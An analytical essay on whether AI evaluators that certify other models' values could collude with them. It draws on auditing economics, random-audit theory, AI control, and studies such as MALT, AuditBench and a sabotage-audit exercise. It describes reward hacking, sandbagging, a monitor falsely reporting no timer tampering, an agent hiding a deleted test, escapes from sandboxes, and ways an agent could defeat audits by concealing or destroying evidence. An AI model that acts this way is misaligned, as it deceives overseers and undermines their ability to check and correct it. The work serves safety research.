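Tirole's condition suggests that raising the agent's penalty for misconduct can backfire, because the agent will then pay more for silence. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) studies this problem in a company whose shareholders use auditors to check a manager. Heavier punishment raises the bribe the manager can offer, and so the cost of preventing collusion. The shareholders should therefore stop short of maximum deterrence, even if they can punish without limit and auditing costs nothing.

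In the model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors cost money but don't collude. A few external audits can make it much cheaper to keep internal auditors honest. In the earlier example, suppose an outside auditor re-examines one in ten of the engineer's clean reports and finds any fault the engineer hid, and the engineer then loses 400. The worker might now lose the job even after paying, so will offer at most 90, which is worth 72 to the engineer. Subtracting the engineer's expected loss of 40 from the outside audits leaves 32, so the company can get honest reports for a little over 32 instead of 80.

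All of this depends on the external auditor being independent of the subject model. An outside institute or a team of people might qualify, and perhaps another developer's model. A second model from the subject's own family would be another internal auditor, even if it were formally designated as external.

Overseers also don't know whether their evaluator is corrupt. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) studies a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. A reward for refusing bribes goes to both kinds, so it is wasted on auditors who would have refused anyway. But without the reward, the dishonest auditors weaken deterrence. With a reward of 80 and a loss of 300 from each concealed fault, and ignoring any effect on the worker's diligence, the reward pays for itself only if more than about 27% of auditors are dishonest.

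### When no bribe is needed

An evaluator that wants what the subject wants will cover for it without payment. If g is the value that the evaluator itself places on the subject's passing, the condition becomes

w > k × B + g.

People have such sympathies too. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers. For an AI with a hidden goal, g could make up nearly all of the right-hand side. Cutting off communication between evaluator and subject would then achieve little, because there would be no bargain to prevent.

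Developers have one advantage over employers. Bergemann and colleagues point out that increasing an AI's reward need not cost money, and that the reward has no upper limit. The expense of honest reporting, the central difficulty for a company, could disappear. They show that when agents hold distinct beliefs about one another, a designer can in principle bring about any outcome by scoring each agent's report based on what the others report, and then adjusting its rewards. They present this as a theoretical benchmark, and it doesn't settle the problem of collusion, since a scheme in which no agent gains by lying alone may still fail when two lie together.

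Another of their results applies more directly to suspect evaluators. A weak monitor, which may be biased, chooses the reward schedule for a stronger agent. The designer can restrict the monitor to a carefully built set of schedules, so that the one it prefers leads the stronger agent to do exactly what the human wants. This works for any pair of biases, even if the designer doesn't know the monitor's. But in the model a bias is a single number, the distance between the action an agent prefers and the right one, and the monitor can observe the stronger agent's bias. A hidden goal about the values of future AI models is much harder to fit into this scheme.

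A reward changes a model's behaviour only if the model cares about it or training has made the model respond to it. An evaluator that cares only about its successor's values won't trade them for any number of points, so w in the condition above would be zero for that evaluator, however large a reward overseers set.

Training is a more promising route than promises, because it can change what the model does without appealing to what it already wants. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver that may misbehave and an auditor that decides whether to inspect its work. At the point where neither gains by changing its behaviour,

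P(solver behaves) = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp),

P(auditor inspects) = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The auditor gets r_catch for catching misconduct and loses r_audit for each inspection and r_fp for a false alarm. The solver gains Ω from misconduct, and r_A − r_M is the difference between its reward for good work and its punishment for bad work that the auditor catches.

With r_catch = 10, r_audit = 1 and r_fp = 2, the solver behaves 75% of the time. Doubling the gap between reward and punishment doesn't change that figure but halves the rate of inspection. The solver now stands to lose twice as much from each inspection, so half as many are enough to cancel out its gain from misconduct. Raising r_catch to 30 increases the share of the time the solver behaves to about 91%, so the auditor's incentives can matter more than the severity of the solver's punishment.

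The balance is unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues kept adjusting the rewards while they trained a solver and an auditor on programming problems, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. This cut hallucinated answers by as much as 52%. The result is good evidence that training can improve an auditor and the model it audits at the same time. However, people can check a program by running it, whereas training an evaluator of values this way would need cases where the overseers already know the right verdict.

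### Random audits of agents that can conceal

Overseers could check some of an evaluator's verdicts at random, but a small sample would catch few of the false certificates. Suppose people re-examine a fifth of the passes and recognise nine in ten of the misaligned subjects they see. With q at 90%, they catch about 16 of the 91 misaligned subjects that passed, and a subject that remains certified still has about an 8% chance of being misaligned. Checks on this scale are much more useful if they deter the evaluator from colluding.

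Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, work out when random audits deter an AI agent. The agent can do a task in an authorised way or an unauthorised one, and if it breaks the rules it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding this. Rare audits are enough to deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- Evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
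- The agent can't find out in advance whether it faces an audit.
- The developer can make the sanction as large as necessary, instead of only withholding the reward for the task.

The audit rate needed is the largest value, over all the ways the agent might conceal the violation, of

(gain from violation − cost of concealment) / (chance that an audit still detects it × sanction).

Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation and faces a sanction of 1,000 if caught. If it can't conceal anything and an audit detects 90% of violations, auditing 1.1% of the time is enough to deter it. If it can spend 4 on concealment that cuts detection to 5%, the developer needs to audit 12% of the time. If it can spend 8 to destroy the evidence, it keeps a profit of 2 at no risk, and no audit rate or sanction will deter it.

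Audits that are too weak to deter violations can be counterproductive. With an audit rate of 0.4%, the agent in this example would break the rules openly, and the chance of catching it would be 0.36%. At 2%, the agent would find it worthwhile to conceal the violation, and the chance of catching it would fall to 0.1%. A developer that increased its audits and then saw fewer violations might mistakenly think the audits were working.

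Audits should be kept secret because an agent that can find out whether one is coming will misbehave only when none is. If finding out reduces the agent's payoff by 3 and unaudited misbehaviour adds 10, its expected payoff is (1 − audit rate) × 10 − 3, so deterring it takes an audit rate of 70%. The size of the sanction doesn't affect this rate, because the agent never risks incurring it. Rare audits with severe sanctions, which seem to need the fewest resources, are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that investigates first. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* considers a related form of secrecy, in which the AI can't tell a test from a real task. Misaligned agents might then sometimes reveal themselves, or behave well in real tasks in case they are tests.

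Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents already had the answers they were supposed to find, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them and looked for ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The first condition held, because the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. The other two failed. The grader was fixed in advance, so it was worth learning about. The worst sanction the agents expected was disqualification, which meant they could lose only the credit for the task. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks the agents discussed, so an agent that stopped honestly would have earned nothing, and cheating was never worse than stopping.

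Overseers could meet some of these conditions with an evaluator. They can store the transcripts where it cannot alter them, and choose which verdicts to recheck only after it has delivered them. The choice should not depend on the verdict, because if overseers recheck only failures, the evaluator can avoid scrutiny by passing the AI it is assessing. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a simulated rational agent suppressed information when the chance of an audit depended on its own report, and reported truthfully when there was a minimum chance of an audit whatever it reported. Language models moved in the same direction, though less cleanly.

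Sanctions are harder because a person who rereads a transcript can establish that a pass was wrong, but usually not that the evaluator knew it. In the worked example, an honest evaluator passes a tenth of misaligned subjects by mistake. A severe sanction would punish those mistakes too, and the evaluator could protect itself by failing more sound subjects. Gans and Holden also warn that a nominal sanction may not change how an AI ranks its options, which is also a problem with rewards.

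The investigator that asks easy questions is the worst case for audits because it never creates the evidence an audit would look for, which is like being able to destroy evidence freely. For that situation, Gans and Holden propose making concealment harder or the violation less attractive, for example by giving agents some credit for stopping. Overseers could make leniency harder to conceal by having someone else repeat a random sample of sessions with tougher questions. The nearest equivalent to credit for stopping is letting an evaluator decline to give a verdict, though some of Lynch and colleagues' judges returned false labels even with that option.

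## From catching harmful actions to certifying values

Most research on whether one AI will cover for another concerns harmful actions rather than values. Researchers in AI control try to get useful work from possibly misaligned models by having a second model check what they do and block or report anything harmful. A weak checker may be easy to trust but unable to follow what a stronger model is doing. Developers may therefore use an untrusted monitor, a model capable enough to do the checking but possibly misaligned itself.

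Overseers test an untrusted monitor with planted cases, such as a transcript containing a known harmful action, and check whether the monitor reports them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes similar tests of the company's monitors, based on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. In *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026), Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues retrained colluding monitors on one form of collusion they had caught. Under most training methods, this cut the rate of uncaught forms from 91% to between 14% and 20%.

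An evaluator that certifies values deserves the same suspicion as an untrusted monitor. But its job is different, and some methods for keeping a monitor honest work less well on it.

### Events and dispositions

People can often establish later whether an AI took a particular action. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to update a set of software tests. The agent deleted one test that it had failed to convert, then said it had converted them all. Anyone with the old and new files can still confirm the deletion.

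It is harder to tell whether the agent is honest. In its reasoning, it mentioned the deleted test and added that most of the functionality was intact. It may have meant to mislead the user, thought the deletion too minor to report, or lost track of it while writing a long summary. Each explanation implies different future behaviour, and an evaluator can't tell from the files which is right. The evaluator would have to examine how the agent reports its failures across many sessions, then assume that it behaves similarly in sessions nobody has seen.

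*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where people can verify success and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Checking whether a model cheated on a coding test is fairly crisp. Developers can therefore report that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default. Judging how much people can infer from that rate about the model's aims is a fuzzy task, and human judgement on such questions may be systematically wrong.

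In most fields, later events expose a mistaken approval. If a monitor approves faulty code, the code may fail and someone will trace the fault. Overseers can't safely wait for events to show that a certificate of a model's values was wrong, because a misaligned model might do serious harm first.

A certificate also combines many pieces of evidence, whereas a monitor can usually judge each action separately. Researchers at the AI Security Institute point out that ten studies suggesting a new model is not scheming are much weaker evidence if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave.

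### What a colluder needs to know

A monitor sees a long stream of actions, most of them harmless. If it approves everything, it will miss the harmful actions planted to test it. To help another model without exposing itself, the monitor has to work out which approvals would further that model's goals, and it may need a signal to do so. Overseers can look for signals or try to disrupt them.

The monitors that Rivera and colleagues trained needed no signal, because they had learned to cover for the same misbehaviour the other model had learned to commit. But monitors without such training might struggle to recognise what the other model was attempting.

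Collusion is usually easier for an evaluator that certifies values than for a monitor that catches harmful actions. An evaluator reviewing a report on Opus 4.8 already knows which model it would be protecting and which verdict would help. It needs no signal from the subject and doesn't have to know what the subject is hiding, because it can give a favourable reading of whatever it finds.

### Thousands of decisions, or one

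In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation triggered the most serious alert. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. Those reports provide a check that doesn't depend on the monitor's honesty, although employees may mostly notice obvious cases.

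Certificates are much rarer. Suppose a developer certifies one model a month and a tenth of the models are misaligned. Only the misaligned models can provide evidence about the evaluator's miss rate, so the developer gets about one informative case a year, and can use it only if it discovers that the model was misaligned. At that pace, it would take years to tell a good evaluator from a very bad one.

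An assessment contains many smaller judgements. The audit of Opus 4.8 had about 2,600 scored sessions, and people can check an individual score much as they would check a monitor's decision. But the evaluator uses those scores to reach a claim about the model only once. It could score every session correctly and then explain away the worst results as products of unrealistic scenarios. Since the scenarios often are unrealistic, the overseers might well agree.

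### Errors that pass for opinions

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) shows how much AI judges can disagree about whether a model has behaved well. Three AI judges assessed 5,000 responses from OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged problems in 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5%.

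Any two judges agreed about 72% of the time on average. That sounds respectable, but judges that flagged responses at random at these rates would have agreed about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The researchers found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules, not from oversights. In one case that reasonable people could judge either way, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 accepted the response because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed accuracy.

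When honest judges disagree on more than a quarter of cases, a colluding evaluator that dishonestly passed another few per cent would hardly stand out, and it could defend each verdict by citing a rule. None of the three judges was consistently strict or lenient across contexts, so overseers couldn't identify the dishonest verdicts just by comparing them with the evaluator's usual standards. Ordinary conversations should cause less disagreement than these scenarios, which deliberately set legitimate principles against each other, but a certificate of values has to cover hard choices too.

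Judges also disagree about actions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four automatic evaluators on the same 2,160 episodes of agents' work. It cites a separate study in which AI judges identified failed episodes only slightly better than chance. The researchers could work out what each evaluator had caught and missed because they had human reference labels, but a disputed value judgement may have no label that everyone accepts.

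*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another. It also suggested that they are better at spotting clear surface signs of danger than at judging nuance or context. A hidden goal is unlikely to leave many such signs.

### What labelled actions make possible

METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents doing software and research tasks, because it was using AI monitors in its own evaluations and had no reliable way to check them. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand. They judged 1,014 benign and found at least one behaviour of interest in the other 1,676.

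METR concentrated on reward hacking (cheating on a task, for example by tampering with the scoring) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It looked for suspicious scores and searched for words such as "cheating", and found 103 cases of reward hacking that nobody had asked for. It found no natural examples of the most serious kinds of sandbagging, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. A second model then edited Claude's reasoning to remove mentions of that instruction, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task".

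With these labels, METR could measure how well a monitor performed. At a false alarm rate of 5% on benign transcripts, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR could also show that monitors missed some obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program faster, slowed the clock that the scorer used, so the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. A comment in the code explained the trick. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero and stated that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

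A year later, Hall and Thompson reran the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only about 80% of the sandbagging. METR had relatively few examples of reward hacking, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even so, newer models seem to have improved much more at catching reward hacking than at catching sandbagging.

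A likely reason is that cheating leaves evidence in the agent's code, while a deliberate failure can look just like an honest one. When METR hid the agent's reasoning from the monitors, they detected reward hacking about as well as before but were clearly worse at detecting sandbagging. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) similarly reports that monitoring is liable to fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue. Sandbagging is the closest that MALT comes to a question about values, because the auditor has to decide why the agent failed. The auditors did worse on it, even though the agents often wrote down their intentions plainly.

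Hall and Thompson found that trying to catch every real problem produced more and more false alarms. They concluded that the auditors they tested weren't suitable when catching nearly every case is vital, but were extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. An overseer could use such an auditor to estimate how often a subject cheats, but it would be much less useful for ruling out a hidden goal that affects behaviour once in ten thousand sessions.

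These results measure how skilled the auditors are, but not whether they would protect another model. The auditors had no obvious reason to protect the agents they were reading about, and Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model will faithfully audit another from the same company. METR told monitors looking for sandbagging which model had produced a transcript, and saw no difference in performance. All the sandbagging came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a Claude monitor had a chance to favour its own family, but a bad score would have had no consequences for the model being monitored.

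### What could serve as labels for values

One option is to ask people narrower questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests models' responses against nine requirements, one of which concerns a flattering tone. Pairs of human annotators judged 180 responses and agreed on 86.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. That is well above the 0.42 that AI judges reached when applying the whole Model Spec, though the two tests used different material. People can evidently agree on a question about values if it is specific enough. On flattery, all three of *EUDAIMONIA*'s AI judges agreed with people much less often than people agreed with each other, but this result is rough because there were only 20 responses for each requirement.

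*UDHRBench* (2026) takes a similar approach to human rights, with people marking which responses contain a violation. AI judges matched the human labels closely, but each did one to three points worse on its own responses than on those of other models, on a combined measure of misses and false alarms. Overseers could use labels like these to look for blind spots that an evaluator shares with the model it evaluates.

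But these labels apply to a model's responses rather than to the model itself, which is what a certificate covers. A model that hides its values during a test will get good labels, and those labels will correctly describe its responses.

Labelling a whole model requires a model whose values people already know. Partly for this reason, Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, because investigators' answers are easy to mark when the correct one is known. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) used instructions to plant hidden behaviours in models, then trained AI auditors to find them. With simple rewards, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by including models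 with no hidden behaviour. With this training, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 matched Opus 4.6 as an auditor and rarely reported hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

Deliberately planted faults probably provide the best labels available, because the people who planted them know they are there. But these labels cover only faults that somebody thought to plant, and a model following a secret instruction may behave differently from one that acquired a goal by accident in training.

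Incidents after release also provide labels. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. An incident can show that a certificate was wrong, but only after people have relied on it. Six reports are also far fewer than the thousands of labels in MALT. A certified model that causes no incidents may have good values, or it may not yet have had a good enough opportunity to misbehave.

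### What makes certification easier

One practical advantage of certification over monitoring is that it can take longer. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report on OpenAI's monitoring, a model in training got out of a supposedly isolated environment in September 2026. Monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. A slower response might have allowed serious damage. An evaluator that takes a week over a certificate delays the release by a week but doesn't let a harmful action through.

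Because there is time, people can investigate more of what the evaluator flags. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor reading 10 million harmless sessions would raise 500,000 false alarms. No company could have people investigate them all, so a monitor on that scale needs a higher threshold and will miss more real problems. The same auditor reading the 2,600 sessions of the Opus 4.8 audit would raise at most 130 false alarms. People already read more transcripts than that in the assessment, so the overseers could set a low threshold and catch more real problems. A low threshold helps if the evaluator is honest but too reluctant to raise alarms, though a colluding evaluator can still keep its suspicion scores low on the sessions with real problems.

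Tests can also be repeated. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends that auditors reconstruct the full history of an interaction and replay it with some of the conditions changed. This is hard with an action on a live system, where other people and programs have since acted. Overseers of an assessment can restore the same simulated situation and run it again with a different investigator, or change one detail to see whether the subject's behaviour changes.

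The complete transcripts also survive if overseers keep them out of the evaluator's reach, which meets Gans and Holden's condition for evidence. Overseers can reexamine the transcripts months later with a better evaluator, or after learning from an incident what to look for. They can also show the transcripts to several reviewers, who need not finish by a deadline or agree on a verdict, though reviewers with similar training may make the same mistakes.

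A subject's internal activity may reveal something that its words do not. The UK's AI Security Institute tested ways of finding models that hide their abilities. Its red team trained some models to imitate weaker ones so closely that their answers gave no obvious sign of it, and prompts designed to make them admit it did not reliably distinguish them from models that were hiding nothing. Methods that used the models' internals were significantly more promising. Monitors can use internals too, as OpenAI's do, but they have to keep the cost per action low. People assessing a single model can use slower, more thorough methods. They still need to know what a suspicious pattern looks like, and they gain little if the possibly misaligned evaluator interprets it for them.

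These advantages come at a price, because the subject is usually in an artificial situation and may know it. A monitor sees real work.

### Which ideas carry over

| Idea from monitoring | Use for certifying values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the checker may be misaligned | Unchanged | A good record doesn't rule out a hidden goal in either job |
| Keep records out of the checker's reach | Unchanged | Later reviewers need the original transcripts |
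| Have people recheck random decisions | Unchanged for session scores, weaker for the final verdict | A session can contain a plain fact, but the verdict is an inference |
| Test with planted cases | Weaker | A realistic planted subject is a whole model with a known goal |
| Retrain after catching collusion | Weaker | Overseers catch few cases and can't easily prove that an error was deliberate |
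| Use several checkers | Weaker | Honest checkers may disagree about values |
| Learn the miss rate from experience | Does not carry over | There are too few verdicts, and the truth may never emerge |
| Disrupt signals between the models | Does not carry over | The evaluator needs no signal |
| Block the harmful act | Does not carry over | The verdict comes before the act |

Planted cases become much harder to make when the goal shifts from catching harmful actions to certifying values, and this is the largest loss that overseers could hope to recover. A planted case for testing a monitor can be a single transcript, and a developer can produce thousands. To test an evaluator's final verdict, the developer has to build a model that has the bad value and conceals it convincingly, which takes far more work per case. Planted transcripts are still useful for testing the judge model that scores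 sessions, since its task is close to a monitor's.

Narrow factual questions leave an evaluator less room for bias. Overseers can ask the evaluator whether the subject altered a file, contradicted its own reasoning or told the user something false, and have people verify a sample of the answers. A final judgement is still needed, but people can make it themselves from facts they have reason to believe.

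### Is monitoring actions enough?

A sceptic could reply that values do harm only through actions, so overseers should monitor actions instead of certifying values. This is partly right, because if monitors could reliably stop every harmful act in time, a misaligned model would be a nuisance but not much of a danger, and no one would need to determine the model's values.

Monitors can catch harmful actions only when they are running. Diario TI reports that the Hugging Face attack began during internal evaluations for which OpenAI had no misalignment monitors switched on. When the company later ran its current monitors on the agents' recorded behaviour, the monitors flagged behaviour from more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That is a good argument for wider monitoring. It also shows that what monitors can catch depends on where people expect trouble, and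 a developer that wrongly trusts a model may watch it less.

Some actions are harmful only because of the motive behind them. When a model fails to find a flaw in a safety experiment, the failure may be honest or deliberate, and the transcript may look the same either way. METR warns that real sandbagging may be impossible to detect from individual transcripts, and that finding it may require comparing performance across many tasks. Overseers who make that comparison are inferring the model's dispositions rather than checking a single action, and certifying a model's values requires the same kind of inference.

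Before there are any actions to monitor, overseers must decide whether to release a model, give it access to valuable systems, or let it help train its successor. They must also choose which model to use as the monitor. People can't read tens of millions of sessions, so a developer that relies on monitoring depends on the values of the model doing it.

Monitoring reduces the harm from a mistaken certificate. Suppose a certified model has a 2.2% chance of being misaligned, as in the earlier example with an evaluator that colludes a tenth of the time, and a monitor would stop nine in ten misaligned models before they did serious harm. If the evaluator and the monitor fail independently, the chance that a certified model is misaligned and gets past the monitor is 0.22%, or about one in 450. If the monitor has the same hidden goal as the misaligned models that were certified, the chance is close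 to 2.2% again.

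## Testing evaluators on models with known hidden goals

Overseers can measure how often an evaluator passes misaligned models by training a model to pursue a goal its developers wouldn't want and to keep quiet about it. The evaluator then investigates the model without knowing the goal, and the people who trained the model grade its report. A good test also includes models with no hidden goal, because an evaluator that called every model misaligned would otherwise get a perfect score.

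### Four human teams

The format comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiment with the model whose hidden goal was to get high scores from reward models. The four teams first explored the model as they liked. The organisers then gave them one example of its odd behaviour and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To pass, a team had to work out that the model was exploiting reward models' errors and list all 52 of them. Teams could easily find quirks by chatting with the model, but that wasn't enough to pass.

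One researcher on the best-performing team found the revealing training documents in 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. They gave the model text about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which concepts became active. The result astonished Anthropic at first because the team seemed to have extracted information that the model had but would not disclose. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same text worked just as well.

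The autoencoder did better on the harder question of why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for the recipe turned up only more recipes. The autoencoder showed that concepts about reward models' errors were active while the model wrote the recipe. The researchers switched these concepts on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

The model had also been trained to hide its goal when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user. When researchers had it write both sides of a conversation, it wrote a user question directly about the reason for its behaviour. A model that had learned to hide a goal for its own reasons might hide it in both roles, so models with deliberately planted goals may be easier to expose.

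Because the investigators were people, collusion wasn't a concern. But a team that has learned the hidden goal can't take part again, so this kind of test is hard to repeat.

### Fifty-six models with a secret

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like. The investigator examined 56 models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, were obvious in ordinary conversation. Others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in certain contexts.

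The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The milder secrecy training had the model imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the tougher kind also penalised confessions.

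The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned the subject at some length and then submitted ten guesses. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right, and they did 16 runs on each subject with each set of tools.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The most helpful additional tool was a second AI that wrote many varied pieces of text for the subject to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs with this tool. On models that had learned from conversations and had the tougher training, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the sets of tools, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

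A miss rate therefore depends on both the evaluator and the kind of model it is tested on. A developer that tested its evaluator only on the easiest models could truthfully report a miss rate of 13%, but that figure might be a poor guide to how the evaluator would perform on a model that had acquired its goal in some other way. Nobody knows which of the four recipes, if any, produces a model that resembles a naturally misaligned one.

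Even the best overall result leaves 42% of the hidden behaviours unfound. If an evaluator passed 42% of misaligned subjects, and one subject in ten was misaligned and the false-alarm rate was 5%, as in the earlier example, a subject that passed would have a 4.7% chance of being misaligned, compared with 1.2% at the earlier miss rate of 10%.

Investigators often had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One subject became drastically more peppy as conversations went on. Summaries of earlier conversations described this directly, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy. Another tool, which altered the subject's internal activity and was meant to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3% because subjects often confessed to misalignment they didn't have and investigators followed the false leads.

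One of the 14 behaviours is quite close to what a lenient evaluator might do. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator limited to conversation rarely discovered this, presumably because it seldom had a reason to claim to work at Anthropic. The investigator did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's messages. The model invented users from Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how it treated people from different companies. When the model had received the milder secrecy training, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with this tool.

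*AuditBench* does not measure how often the investigator would call a faulty model sound or a sound one faulty, and both errors matter for certificates. Every subject had a planted behaviour and the investigator was told to find one, so the results show only how often it named the right fault. Haiku 4.5 is also well behind current models, so newer evaluators would probably miss less.

### Three saboteurs and two decoys

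*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's own audit procedure on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic but had not learned to hide it, and two were benign. An automated auditor ran the models through about 700 scenarios, with the settings Anthropic would use before a real release, and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real assessments, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

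Bowman classified all five models correctly. Bowman put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and would have tried hard to block their broad release. Bowman put it below 50% for the benign models, but still found some concerns that a real audit would have followed up.

On its own, the automated auditor would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had average scores similar to those of the benign models, and the auditor did not identify them as saboteurs in its overall summary. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other erratic behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

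This is encouraging about the lowest layer of the assessment but not about the top one, where it is bad news. If a colluding evaluator deliberately left incriminating sessions out of its summary, overseers who discovered the omission might well blame the same problem rather than collusion.

A human reader was needed partly because even the benign models in the game misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released. All three saboteurs would have stood out on their scores alone if compared with the released version of Sonnet 4.5. But these saboteurs were about as easy to catch as an auditor could hope for, because they sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain, and some of them stated their intentions in their reasoning. Like METR, Treutlein and colleagues expect models that merely underperform to be much harder to catch, and they had not seen their automated auditors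 effectively compare average performance over many tasks.

Before the game, the researchers used one of the two benign models to grade how often each of the five models committed sabotage. This grader was a version of Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, and the other four models were further trained versions of it, so it was grading itself and its own derivatives. It reported clear sabotage by the saboteurs and none by the benign models, which fits how the researchers had trained them. But the most notable misbehaviour that Bowman found in a benign model came from this one, which had given a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor in one of the scenarios.

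That single transcript shows that a model can grade related models accurately in one setting and mislead people about what it has monitored in another, but it doesn't establish a motive.

### Finding a goal and reporting it

Tests on models with known hidden goals measure whether an evaluator can find such a goal, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would report one it wanted to protect.

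In *AuditBench*, a Claude model investigated versions of Llama that belonged to a fictional company. It had no obvious reason to cover for them, and reporting its findings would not affect them. In the sabotage exercise, the subjects wanted to harm Anthropic. An auditor that secretly wanted future Claude models to keep some other value would lose nothing by exposing these subjects, and might gain the overseers' trust. Such an auditor could get a perfect score in both exercises and still falsely certify a model that shared its goal.

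If the evaluator has no wish to protect the models with planted goals, testing it on them measures m, the honest miss rate, but gives no information about q, the chance that the evaluator colludes.

Tests of an evaluator's ability are still useful for judging its willingness. Suppose an evaluator detects the hidden goal in 95% of models planted with a certain kind of goal when nothing depends on the verdict, but later does so in only 60% of similar models that would face retraining. Lack of skill can't explain the drop. Without the first result, overseers might have attributed the second to a difficult test.

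### No misses in 300 cases

Suppose that overseers give an evaluator 300 planted cases and it reports every one. Its miss rate could still be above zero. If the evaluator misses a fraction m of cases like these, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − m)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so m ≈ 1%.

If an evaluator misses none of 300 test cases, the overseers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of cases gives this bound. A single miss in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

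Suppose the evaluator recognises 80% of the cases as tests and would report honestly on those whatever its goals. Only the other 60 cases show how it behaves when it thinks a subject is real. With no misses in 60, the bound is about 5%. To return to 1%, the overseers would need 1,500 planted cases, of which the evaluator would recognise 1,200.

The miss rate affects how much a certificate can be trusted. If one subject in ten is misaligned and the evaluator wrongly flags 5% of aligned subjects, a subject that passes has about a 0.1% chance of being misaligned when the evaluator misses 1% of misaligned subjects. The chance rises to about 0.6% when it misses 5% of them.

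The 60 remaining cases may also provide less evidence than they seem to. An evaluator may behave well without being sure that it is being tested. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a model might commit sabotage only when it is certain that the situation is real. An evaluator with the same policy would report honestly whenever it had a doubt, and it might doubt all 300 planted cases.

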